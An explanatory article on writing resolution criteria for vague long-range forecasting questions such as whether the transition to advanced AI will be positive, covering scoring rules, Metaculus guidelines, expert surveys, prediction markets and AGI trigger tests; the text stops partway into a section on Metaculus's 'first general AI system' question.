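# How to write resolution criteria for vague long-range questions, such as whether the transition to advanced AI will be positive

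## What does a forecasting question need before it can be settled?

A forecasting question asks people to give a probability, date or number for something still unknown, so that someone can later look up the answer and score them. To make this possible, the question needs resolution criteria, the text that specifies which facts, from which source and by which date, resolve it to Yes, No or a number. For "Will it rain in Geneva tomorrow?", naming a weather station is nearly enough. Criteria are much harder to write for "Will the transition to advanced AI be positive?", a theme on which the forecasting website Metaculus has run a question, because the main words each have several meanings and the answer may be decades away.

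According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, most people who made long-term forecasts did not state them precisely, which is one reason nobody has managed to evaluate such forecasts rigorously enough to learn much from them.

### Scores and platforms

Metaculus lists three usual forms for a question: whether an event will happen by some date, when it will happen, and what value some quantity will take. The first, a Yes/No question, is the easiest to score. A common method is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the question resolves Yes (a gap of 0.2) and 0.64 if it resolves No (a gap of 0.8). Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

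The score squares the error so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 80% and reports it can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 90% instead gives 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17, which is worse, and reporting 70% also gives 0.17. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Some plausible-looking rules lack it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards the probability given to the right answer. Under that rule, a person asked whether a fair die will show a six does better on average by saying 5% than by saying one in six. Metaculus bases its own scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, which is also a proper rule but penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than squaring does.

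A single score is almost no evidence of a forecaster's skill, since an 80% forecast may have been exactly right even if the event didn't happen. Measuring skill takes many questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports how language models did on 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 0.134 and GPT-5 averaged 0.149. About 29% of the questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster who knew only that rate could have answered 29% every time and scored about 0.21. When the differences are this small, a question that never resolves is a real loss, because nobody's forecasts on it can be scored.

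The main places where people answer such questions differ in who takes part and what they stand to gain. On Metaculus, anyone with an account can forecast, and nobody buys or sells anything. The site combines the forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Tournaments add cash prizes for people who beat the other forecasters. Some competitors are now bots, but *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus analyses, found that the site's best human forecasters were still ahead of individual bots as of May.

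On Polymarket, a prediction market, traders buy tokens that each pay one dollar if a given outcome wins and nothing if it loses, so a price of 30 cents amounts to a forecast of about 30%. Manifold is similar but uses play money, called mana. Anyone can open a market there on any subject, and whoever opens it normally decides how it is settled.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that collects new forecasts about AI every month. According to FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel includes over 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions) and 1,400 members of the public. Because LEAP is a survey, it has no market price to track. Its aim, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), is to find out what these groups believe about AI's capabilities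 and effects, and why.

Wording matters more in a prediction market than in a survey. When a token is worth either a dollar or nothing, the interpretation of one adjective can decide who gets paid. Polymarket tells traders to read the rules before trading because the rules, not the market's title, determine the outcome. A survey can tolerate more vagueness, unless someone wants to know which respondents were right. Distant dates are a separate problem for markets. *Scoring Rules*, a comparison of scoring methods, notes that judging forecasters by profit discourages them from forecasting on long-term questions.

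### Metaculus's rules for writers

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Two people may read the same text carefully and interpret it in different but equally reasonable ways. One of them will then get a poor score through no fault of their own. The combined forecast will also be worse, because it averages answers to two different questions.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask for criteria that leave little discretion to whoever resolves the question. Writers should define their terms, pedantically if necessary, and where possible rely on figures that a dependable public source publishes regularly. They should specify in advance how the question resolves in any edge cases they can foresee, and include fall-back criteria in case the source stops publishing or something else unexpected happens.

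The advice about sources matters because sources can fail within months. Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 of their questions by hand, all only a few months old. Three had no valid answer because data were missing. A US government shutdown had interrupted one data series, and the permitted sources had never published the figures needed for the other two. According to the same paper, about 8% of Metaculus questions have historically closed without an answer.

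Closing a question in this way is called annulment, and no forecast on an annulled question counts, though Metaculus has used two separate labels since April 2023. A question resolves "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, for instance because reports conflict. It is "Annulled" when the facts are clear enough but the question's wording doesn't determine an answer. Vague questions mostly have the second problem. Everyone might agree on how AI had affected wages, wars and life expectancy by 2060 and still disagree on whether the transition had been "positive".

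Metaculus rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it judges the question important enough to deserve the effort. That limit is tight even for questions about things like drug approvals and bond yields. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, carefully resolving such questions took 13 minutes on average with AI assistance, and up to 55 minutes in the slowest cases. A question about the outcome of a whole technological transition could be accepted only under the exception for importance.

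### The clairvoyance test

The guidelines also include a test that Metaculus credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the criteria were met. The clairvoyant has no uncertainty about events, so any doubt about the answer must come from the wording.

"Will the US decline as a world power?" cannot be settled as written, because even someone who knew every future treaty, price and battle would have to ask what "decline" meant. Metaculus also gives the example of whether an AI will show a goal that its human creators did not supply, and asks how anyone would define such a goal or tell one from another.

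It recommends breaking the theme into several questions that a clairvoyant could answer. For American decline, it suggests asking whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency, and whether US debt held by the public will rise above 200% of GDP. Replacing a vague word with something people can observe and check is called operationalising it. Each replacement is a proxy, a measurable quantity or event used in place of the thing one wants to know.

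Even Metaculus's examples need revision, because only the GDP question has a deadline. Without one, a clairvoyant could confirm that the dollar had lost its place, but would have to keep looking forever to confirm that it never would. This is easy to fix by adding a date, which Metaculus's own rules require. Interpreting the answers is harder. The US could fall to second place in GDP because another country grew faster, while Americans became richer and kept all their allies. Somebody who knew all three results would still have to decide how much each one counts as evidence of decline, and the guidelines offer no method for that.

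Tetlock described the same difficulty at an Edge (2015) master class. He said tournament questions have to be rigorously resolvable and therefore "micro", while the issues people care about are macro. He proposed clusters of small questions around each big one, but claimed only "some evidence" that clustering would work.

### How questions go wrong

A question can pass the clairvoyance test and still be bad. The most useful catalogue of how this happens with AI questions is Parallel's *Best practices for question writing*, which lists six failure modes. It comes from Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, who created the AI Forecasting Dictionary at Parallel, a set of standard definitions that question writers can cite instead of inventing their own.

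Ambiguity, where a term has many meanings, is a familiar problem. The usual example is AGI (artificial general intelligence), roughly an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Parallel's *Open Problems* lists "big, vague, important terms" among the things its makers had not worked out, though a dictionary should be able to fix this. It could give one definition of AGI, or number the rival definitions and let writers choose.

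A question is underspecified when its criteria don't cover something that could well happen. Suppose a question resolves Yes if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than human listeners. If an article then finds that the software makes fewer errors in some domains but more in most others, the criteria don't determine how the question should resolve.

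In a spurious resolution, the question's text gives an answer, but a silly one. For example, "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" could have resolved Yes if the US government had taken over Ford for reasons related to car manufacturing and Ford happened to own a self-driving research division.

Trivial pathways are harder to spot, because the question looks fine and resolves properly. Parallel's example is a question about when an agent without hardcoded knowledge will play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level. The writer wanted to learn about progress in physical reasoning, but few people were entering the yearly competition, so the forecast depended almost entirely on whether anyone with money and competence would try.

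A question can also have badly chosen parameters. A question about when machines will be able to do 100% of jobs may have a very different answer from one about 99.999%, because a few odd occupations resist automation for uninteresting reasons (Parallel suggests underwater basket weaving). The 100% was meant to express "nearly everything", but it makes the answer depend on those few occupations.

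The last failure mode is a question that rewards forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. On "Will the world end in 2024?", a forecaster who wants points should enter the lowest probability the site allows, whatever they believe, because no one will be left to receive points if the answer is Yes. The same is true of any question about whether AI will kill everyone.

*Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) instead groups the problems by whom they harm, distinguishing ambiguous, misaligned and uncompelling questions. Juan Gil was then a visiting fellow at the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

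His ambiguous case is a bet from 2016 on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly from a cultured animal product for under $100. The bet concerned only one menu item over five years, but as the deadline approached, the two sides could not tell what "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant" covered. One candidate was a company's test kitchen that at first gave the food away. They appointed an arbiter, who ruled without being certain the ruling was correct.

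A question is misaligned when its letter (what the text literally requires) differs from its spirit (what its author wanted to find out), even if its criteria are perfectly clear. Gil's example is a betting contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the contract required the US Department of Defense to confirm that the missile had left North Korean airspace. The department declined to discuss the matter, so the contract resolved No, and traders who had bet on a launch lost their money. Anyone who wanted a forecast of the launch had probably still got a decent one, because the traders had been thinking about missiles. If the traders had foreseen the problem, they would have forecast the Pentagon's disclosure policy instead, and the asker would not have got the forecast they wanted.

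An uncompelling question may be clear and ask about the right thing, but too few people find it worth their time. This matters most on sites like Metaculus, where interest provides much of the motivation that money provides elsewhere.

The two lists match fairly well. Parallel's ambiguity and underspecification both fall under what Gil calls ambiguity, while spurious resolutions and trivial pathways fall under misalignment, as does the "100% of jobs" example. Gil deliberately leaves out the end-of-the-world incentive, treating it as a fault in the scoring rather than the wording.

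### Exactness against relevance

Fixing one of Gil's problems tends to worsen another. Tighter criteria protect forecasters by leaving an arbiter less room to decide unpredictably or corruptly, but they also leave less room to correct for wording that doesn't capture what the question was meant to ask. Gil concludes that some looseness can be worth keeping when such a mismatch looks likely and people trust the arbiter to follow the spirit of the question. Forecasters then have to predict how the arbiter will rule as well as what will happen.

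Manifold Markets' *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold* argues that a hard focus on objective criteria makes questions very narrow, and compares it to a drunk searching under the streetlight because that is where the light is. Manifold instead lets the person who asks the question judge the result, so that "Will I enjoy moving to Miami" becomes a legitimate market. This works for the Miami question because the judge has privileged access to the facts, but no one has that kind of access to whether humanity did well out of AI.

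The work of Bosse and colleagues gives a fair idea of which questions are easy to settle. Their system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after removing duplicates and any that its checkers did not give the top rating for quality, clarity and ease of resolution. The remaining questions include whether US customs would report at least 800 pounds of fentanyl seized in November 2025, and whether Spain's ten-year bond yield would end the year below France's. Comparing these with long-range questions is a little unfair, since the system was meant to produce questions that would resolve within three months.

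Two approaches can reduce the risk of writing a precise question about the wrong thing. Gil suggests asking about a range of proxies at once, though this spreads forecasters' attention thinner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes that US agencies involve the officials who will use the forecasts in writing the questions, so that someone can object when a draft makes this mistake.

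A question that is easy to settle is often open to the objection that it doesn't measure what people wanted to know. Metaculus rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as ambiguous, and prefers to ask what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. If the report still exists, anyone will be able to look up the answer in a minute. But the score could drop ten points without anything most people would call a collapse.

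## What is left undecided in the phrase "a positive transition"?

Anyone choosing proxies for "a positive transition to advanced AI" first has to decide what those proxies stand for. The phrase leaves five things open: whom the transition has to be good for, what it has to be better than, when to check, what counts as good, and who does the checking. "Advanced AI" also needs defining, which platforms handle with long definitions of AGI. A question about a bond yield leaves the same five things open in principle, but the answers are usually obvious.

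### One future, opposite answers

Suppose that by 2060 AI systems do nearly all the work. Average income has doubled since 2025, people typically live to 95, and AI has killed nobody. One company owns the systems, including those that run police forces and armies, and no election, court or rival will ever be able to remove it. So far it has governed mildly. The phrase "a positive transition" leaves undecided whether this outcome would count.

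The transition was probably good for the average person alive in 2060, who is richer than their parents and will live longer. People born in 2200 may get the same comforts, but they will never have a say in who rules them, and everything they have depends on the company staying mild. Digital beings may count too. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists their rights among the challenges that could determine how well the future goes. The AI systems doing all that work might be able to suffer, and there could be far more of them than humans. Some people would go further and drop the focus on humans altogether. Isaac Grosof, a reader commenting on Aaronson and Barak's essay *Five Worlds of AI*, said he felt no special tie to his own species and cared whether beings of some kind would have interesting and joyous lives.

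The phrase also doesn't say what the transition should be compared with. Life in 2060 is better than life in 2025, at least materially. But income doubles in 35 years if it grows by only 2% a year, and a world without advanced AI might have managed that and kept its elections. Compared with that world, the transition brought some extra years of life but also a ruler nobody can remove. It looks worse still against the best transition humanity could have achieved. The clairvoyant who helps with badly worded questions can't help here, because even someone who sees the whole future doesn't see what would have happened without advanced AI.

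The date matters because the company's rule has only just begun in 2060. By 2300 it may have had decent managers for two centuries, or it may have had a terrible one. "Permanently" is also hard to judge, because an observer can only confirm that the company hasn't lost power yet. Nor is it clear when a transition is over. Aaronson and Barak point out that humanity could move from one of their worlds to another, so a verdict that was right in 2050 might be wrong by 2150.

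Even with all of that fixed, people can disagree about what is good. Someone who cares only about how pleasant and healthy lives are will probably call the company's world a success, but someone who thinks people must be able to govern themselves will call it a disaster, however comfortable everyone is. The second view fits how some researchers define catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which an MIT group asked 272 experts about AI catastrophes. The definition covered more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, but also "civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy". By that definition, the company's takeover is a catastrophe even if nobody dies.

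Finally, the phrase leaves open who decides whether the transition was positive. A poll of the public in 2060 might find a large majority in favour of the company, especially if its AI systems write the news. A panel of today's political philosophers, given the same facts, might well disagree. Experts and the public already differ a lot about AI. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The respondents were predicting rather than judging a known result, so part of the gap may come from different expectations about what will happen. Still, choosing "experts" or "the public" as the judge is likely to affect how the question resolves.

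### What a threshold can fix

Some of these gaps are matters of degree. Nearly everyone would agree that a transition was good for "most people" if it left 99% of them better off, and that it wasn't if it helped only 20%, but they may be unsure where the line falls between those figures. The writer can set the threshold at 60%. That number is arbitrary, much as a legal drinking age is, but people who would have chosen 55% or 70% lose little by accepting it.

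The dispute about the company is different, because the two sides may agree on every number. Imagine that a writer tries to settle it with an index. The 2060 world scores 0.8 for material welfare and −0.9 for self-government (both figures are invented), and the index gives welfare a weight of *w* and self-government the rest:

0.8*w* − 0.9(1 − *w*)

If anything above zero counts as positive, the answer is Yes when *w*, the weight on welfare, is more than about 0.53. Weighing welfare and self-government equally gives −0.05, which is a No, while putting 60% of the weight on welfare gives 0.12, which is a Yes. The writer can't choose *w* without taking a side in the argument the index was meant to settle. A person who regards self-government as a right that no amount of money can offset won't accept any value of *w*.

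One rough way to tell the two problems apart is to propose choosing the number by coin toss. If neither side minds, they were unsure about degree, but if one says this would make the result meaningless, they probably disagree about values.

A writer can always make the question resolvable by naming a single standard, such as average life satisfaction in 2060. But the question is then "misaligned", in Gil's term, for anyone who holds a different standard.

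Some of these gaps are only partly questions of value. Writing "2060" into a question fixes the date, for example, but it also leaves out everyone born afterwards, which many people would regard as a moral choice. Whether AI systems can suffer is a question of fact that nobody yet knows how to check, while how much their suffering should count is a question of value. Even people with identical values may lack the evidence to compare the outcome with a world without advanced AI.

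### Metaculus's question for 2300

The best-known attempt at a numerical forecast of whether the transition as a whole will be positive is Metaculus' *Will there be a positive transition* (2020), a question about the arrival of "radically smarter-than-human" AI. Metaculus opened it on 23 April 2020 and plans to resolve it on 1 January 2300. "Radically smarter-than-human" sets a higher bar than most definitions of AGI, but someone forecasting from the title still has to decide what "positive" means.

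The Metaculus forecast has barely moved from 50% since early 2025, when the question had 387 forecasters, with a median of 50.0% and a mean of 50.1%. A copy from later that year shows 415 forecasters at 50.8%, with a range from 22% to 70%, which on Metaculus normally covers the middle half of the forecasts. The question now has 451 forecasters, and the forecast is 50%.

How these people classify futures like the company's could make a large difference. A separate Metaculus question, *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), is about whether AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did will leave a single power in charge of the world. The forecast stood at 50% with 54 forecasters, and a later listing has it at 33% with 59. If the true chance is 33%, two people who agree on that and on everything else could still differ by up to 33 percentage points about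 a "positive transition", because one accepts rule by a single power and the other doesn't. That is an upper limit because some singletons would be kind or democratic enough to satisfy nearly everyone, and others would be horrible by any standard.

### Five grades from extremely good to extremely bad

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, rather than choosing between Yes and No. The five are "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The full wording appears in Manifold's *The probability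 of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a market on how the next survey will turn out.

Asking for the probability of each of several outcomes separates people who expect a mediocre future from people who think it will be either wonderful or terrible. A Yes/No question can't do this, because it records only one percentage per person. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to an extremely good one.

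The five grades let respondents indicate how good or bad an outcome is, but each respondent still decides what makes it good. "Humanity" might or might not include people born centuries from now. To judge an outcome "on balance", respondents have to add up the good and the bad, but the wording doesn't specify how much each should count. One researcher could rate the company's world "on balance good" and another "on balance bad", even if they expected exactly the same events.

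A small change in the examples can also move a future from one grade to another. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's earlier survey from 2012 and 2013, now online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), used the same five grades but explained "extremely bad" as "existential catastrophe". Philosophers normally use that term for any permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, including one that leaves everybody alive. A respondent who knew this could have put permanent rule by one company in the worst grade. Fewer people would think to put it there when the example is extinction, as in the AI Impacts version.

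Müller and Bostrom's respondents as a whole gave the two good grades a combined 52% of the probability. The figure was 41% among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 60% among researchers from a list of the hundred most cited in the field. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, though the theoretical side also includes people from a conference on AGI, who gave the good grades 53%. The grades don't show whether the philosophers expected worse events or had higher standards for a good one.

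AI Impacts has kept its wording steady, so its results can at least be compared over time. Nearly all the questions in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which covered 2,778 researchers, were the same as in 2022 and 2016. The latest survey appeared in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

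The result that attracted the most attention came from a narrower question, about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3% and the median 10%, up from a median of 5% in 2023. This result is easy to confuse with the one for the "extremely bad" grade, whose median was also 5% in 2022. The Manifold market depends on whether that grade's median will exceed 5% in the survey answered in 2024. A trader who bought Yes because of the 10% figure would have been relying on the answer to a different question.

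### Yudkowsky's "okay"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that advanced AI will most likely kill everyone, has gone further than most in defining a good result. In Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, he asks traders what the reason for an "okay" outcome would be. An outcome counts as okay only if the future contains at least 20% of the value that humanity could have attained if everything had gone right, and existing humans don't die or suffer some other awful fate.

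This answers several of the open questions. Yudkowsky means value in a "cosmopolitan" sense, so the beneficiaries are existing people and other beings whose lives are worth having. The baseline is the best attainable future. As a standard, he points to Coherent Extrapolated Volition, his idea of what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly.

The 20% threshold is still vague because it is 20% of a quantity that nobody can measure and many people don't believe in. If most of the attainable value lies in filling other galaxies with happy life, the company's world may fail the test simply because the company never leaves the solar system. Most of its citizens would not consider their lives a failure for that reason. People who reject the standard have no more reason to accept a threshold of 20% than one of 2%.

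Yudkowsky's second condition is much closer to something a clairvoyant could check, but he makes an exception to it in one of the options he lists. In that option, present civilisation collapses before anyone builds powerful AGI and a wiser civilisation replaces it, which he counts as okay even if many people alive today die.

The prices on this market divide up the okay outcomes by cause, but they don't measure how likely an okay outcome is. The leading option, at 17%, is that some fairly simple training method makes an AI reliably kind. Two traders who put the chance of doom at 1% and 99% could agree on that price.

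Yudkowsky also warns traders that people tend to give a category more probability when it is broken into many parts, so listing fifteen ways for things to go well can make a good result seem more likely than it is. One trader on Manifold complained that the market is a "keynesian beauty contest", in which people bet on what others will choose rather than on what they believe. This is hard to avoid when the market closes in 2200.

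### Five worlds and three ways to choose

Aaronson and Barak describe five futures instead of using a single scale. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls, and AI becomes useful but disappointing. In Futurama, AI matters about as much as the industrial revolution did, remains a tool, and does a lot of good on the whole. AI-Dystopia has much the same technology as Futurama, but it brings mass surveillance and job losses, enriches a tiny elite, and leaves people unable to resist by refusing orders. In the last two futures, AI systems can improve without human help. These systems act like benevolent gods in Singularia and wipe out humanity in Paperclipalypse.

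The 2060 company fits two of these worlds, even though they come with descriptions of what happens and so look easier to judge than "positive". Rising incomes and longer lives suggest Futurama, while a ruler whom nobody can disobey suggests AI-Dystopia. Aaronson and Barak acknowledge that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia, just as people now disagree about whether modern civilisation is a triumph over poverty or an unequal mess. When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where a world of cyborgs would fit, Aaronson replied that it would depend on whether one saw life as a cyborg as "heaven, hell, or neither". Another reader wanted to add a world in which the changes are so mixed that whether they are good overall is a matter of opinion.

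Forecasters can nevertheless bet on the five worlds. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) is due to resolve in January 2050. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* is set to resolve in 2150, because its author thought 2050 might be too early to tell. Manifold's moderators in 2150 will choose the world based on their opinions.

Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* also runs to 2150, but its author promises to decide the outcome, choosing the closest world if none fits. The author plans to use the market's probabilities as a guide, unless they seem mistaken or manipulated, and admits that the result is "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market". This rule is partly circular, because traders who expect the author to follow the probabilities have a reason to forecast those probabilities.

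The table gives the shares on all three, followed by three ways to turn them into a chance of a "positive transition".

| | Metaculus, July 2025 | Manifold, moderators decide | Manifold, author decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |
| Futurama or Singularia | 47% | 74% | 55% |
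| The same, if AI doesn't fizzle | 53% | 82% | 59% |
| Singularia, if it's that or Paperclipalypse | 55% | 84% | 39% |

A reader might reasonably prefer any of the last three rows. The first adds up the good worlds. The second leaves out AI-Fizzle because no transition takes place in it. The third keeps only the worlds with AI far beyond human abilities, which is closest to Metaculus's question for 2300. On Metaculus all three readings are within five points of 50%, so we can't tell from a forecast of about 50% which one people have in mind. In a later copy of the Metaculus question, with 245 forecasters, Futurama is higher, at 30.6%, and the next two worlds are almost unchanged.

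The two Manifold markets offer the same five worlds and end in the same year, yet they give 84% and 39% on the last row. We shouldn't read much into the gap, because the markets are small and use play money, and a trader who spotted it would have to wait more than a century to be sure of collecting. One trader, asked why anyone would bet on one of these worlds, said that the price might go up.

Some traders on the moderators' market also asked which of the five worlds their own scenarios belonged to. One asked what happens if there are several gods and only some are benevolent. Another asked whether it counts as AI-Fizzle if a world war stops AI research while the technology is still advancing. Both scenarios could come up in a serious forecast, and the descriptions of the worlds don't settle either.

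### What a figure near 50% can mean

Forecasters who agree completely about the future could produce nearly the same numbers as Metaculus's, a 50% forecast with a range of 22% to 70%, if they understand "positive" differently. The 50% might also mean that they understand the question in the same way and think it could go either way. The range shows that many of them aren't at 50%, so perhaps they disagree about what will happen.

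Suppose that 100 forecasters all give a 25% chance to a future in which people flourish and govern themselves, 45% to something like the company's rule, and 30% to catastrophe. Fifty of them take "positive" to mean that humanity avoids catastrophe, so they enter 70%. The other fifty take it to require flourishing, so they enter 25%. The mean and the median are both 47.5%, and the middle half of the forecasts runs from 25% to 70%. These figures are close to what Metaculus had in 2025, but no one in this group gives either version of the question a 47.5% chance. If one forecaster switched to the more lenient reading without learning anything new about AI, a simple median would jump to 70%.

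This doesn't show that the real forecasters are divided in this way, since some may enter 50% just to say that they have no idea. On a narrower Metaculus question, will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), 142 forecasters put the chance at 2%. If the people answering the broad question think similarly, most of the probability they give to a transition that isn't positive must go to futures in which humans survive. The two questions aren't strictly comparable, since extinction could come more than five years after AGI.

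Different questions may also attract different forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) points to an odd pair of forecasts on Metaculus at the time: 11% for Paperclipalypse, which the blog takes to require human extinction before 2050, and 1.5% for human extinction by 2100. The second should be at least as high as the first, because it includes any extinction before 2050. The blog guesses that different people were answering the two questions. Some of them may also have read Paperclipalypse more broadly and chosen it for bad futures that fall short of extinction.

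AI researchers' worries fit the idea that "not positive" covers a lot besides extinction. In the survey that Portfolio describes, roughly 70% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations, and about as many did in growing inequality. The figure for a powerful AI with badly set goals was 46%. These figures measure concern about the next thirty years, not probability, but they suggest that many researchers would hesitate to call the company's world a success. A commenter on the five-worlds essay thought that people concerned with AI's effects fall into two camps, one focused on Futurama versus AI-Dystopia and the other on Singularia versus Paperclipalypse. If so, the two camps would mean different things by the same 50%.

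Several other figures in this area are near one half, but they measure different things, so they don't show that informed people agree on even odds. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave the two good grades an average probability of 52%. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a survey in which 48.5% of 103 researchers expected AI to have a good long-run effect on humanity. This second figure is a share of people, and each of those fifty researchers could be 95% sure of a good effect.

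Metaculus's 50% would be of very little use to a government deciding whether to spend money on preventing a takeover by one company. Some forecasters may have counted such a takeover as a success, and the government couldn't tell from the number how many did.

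## How do platforms decide that advanced AI has arrived?

A question about how the transition to advanced AI went doesn't apply until someone can say that the transition has happened. Metaculus has questions beginning "Five years after AGI", on subjects such as extinction, extreme poverty and American employment, and none of them can resolve without a date for AGI. A question's trigger condition is the event that must happen before the rest of the question applies. If the condition is met three years too early, the "five years after" figures describe a world only two years into the real transition. If it is never met, nobody gets a score on the questions that depend on it.

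Most triggers are lists of tests an AI system has to pass. Others rely on a company's announcement or a jump in economic growth.

### Metaculus's "weakly general" AI

Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is one of two Metaculus questions that people often cite as forecasts of AGI. Metaculus originally published it as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, then changed the title but kept the four tests. A system has to be able to:

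- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges chatted by text with hidden people and programs and tried to tell them apart
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve ("The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big")
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
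- learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

A single "unified" system has to do all of this. It must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress during the game.

In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, suggested that the Atari game was the only criterion for weak AGI still unmet. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), the claim was that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. All three claims have problems.

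The Turing claim presumably rests on a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4.5 fooled most judges in five-minute text chats. No one can check whether that would have won a Loebner silver medal, because the contest was last held in 2019 and nobody ever won the medal. The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as Ambiguous after 33 days, probably for that reason. Metaculus still has another question on how many years after the silver Turing test AGI will follow, and the median answer from 41 forecasters is 1.3 years.

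*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the LessWrong forum, argued that this test was the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can try to expose a chatbot by asking how to make a chemical weapon and seeing whether it politely refuses on principle. A company could train a model not to respond this way, but only if it wanted a model that was good at passing for human.

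GPT-3 didn't meet Metaculus's 90% Winograd requirement. It came very close to 90% on the original schemas, but scored about 78% on Winogrande, the harder set that Metaculus names as an example. GPT-4 scored about 88% on Winogrande. Newer models very probably pass. Their developers have mostly stopped publishing Winogrande scores, but anyone with access to a model could run the test in an afternoon.

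GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT math section, well above the roughly 600 that the question requires. Blockchain.News describes the requirement as "approximately 75% SAT accuracy", which confuses a percentile with a percentage and leaves out the limit on training data. That limit is the main obstacle, because companies train their models on a large part of the public internet, where old SAT exams are easy to find, and rarely disclose exactly what they used. A system could get every answer right and still fail because of its training data, and outsiders would be unable to tell.

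That leaves *Montezuma's Revenge*. Specialised agents explored all 24 rooms years ago, but only after thousands of hours of play. Nobody appears to have published a run by a general system that meets the conditions. The nearest thing may be a September 2026 playthrough of *Portal*, a 3D puzzle game, described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. An enthusiast known as CozyBlaze ran it using OpenAI's current flagship model. The game stayed paused while the model processed each step, and the model received the player's position as well as screenshots. Metaculus allows only visual inputs and standard controls, so a similar run of the Atari game wouldn't count. CozyBlaze also says the *Portal* run shouldn't count as a benchmark.

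The requirement of a unified system is also hard to apply. Mollick's list credits three different models, but Metaculus requires a single system. A newer model can probably do everything those three could, but it's less clear what counts as part of the "system". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, using ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test). With an adapter from OpenAI that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, the score was 99.9%. Metaculus only excludes systems "cobbled together" from specialised parts, so a model with a general-purpose memory adapter would probably qualify, but one with a tool built for a single Atari game might not.

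### The "first general AI system"

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets four harder tests that at least some humans can pass.

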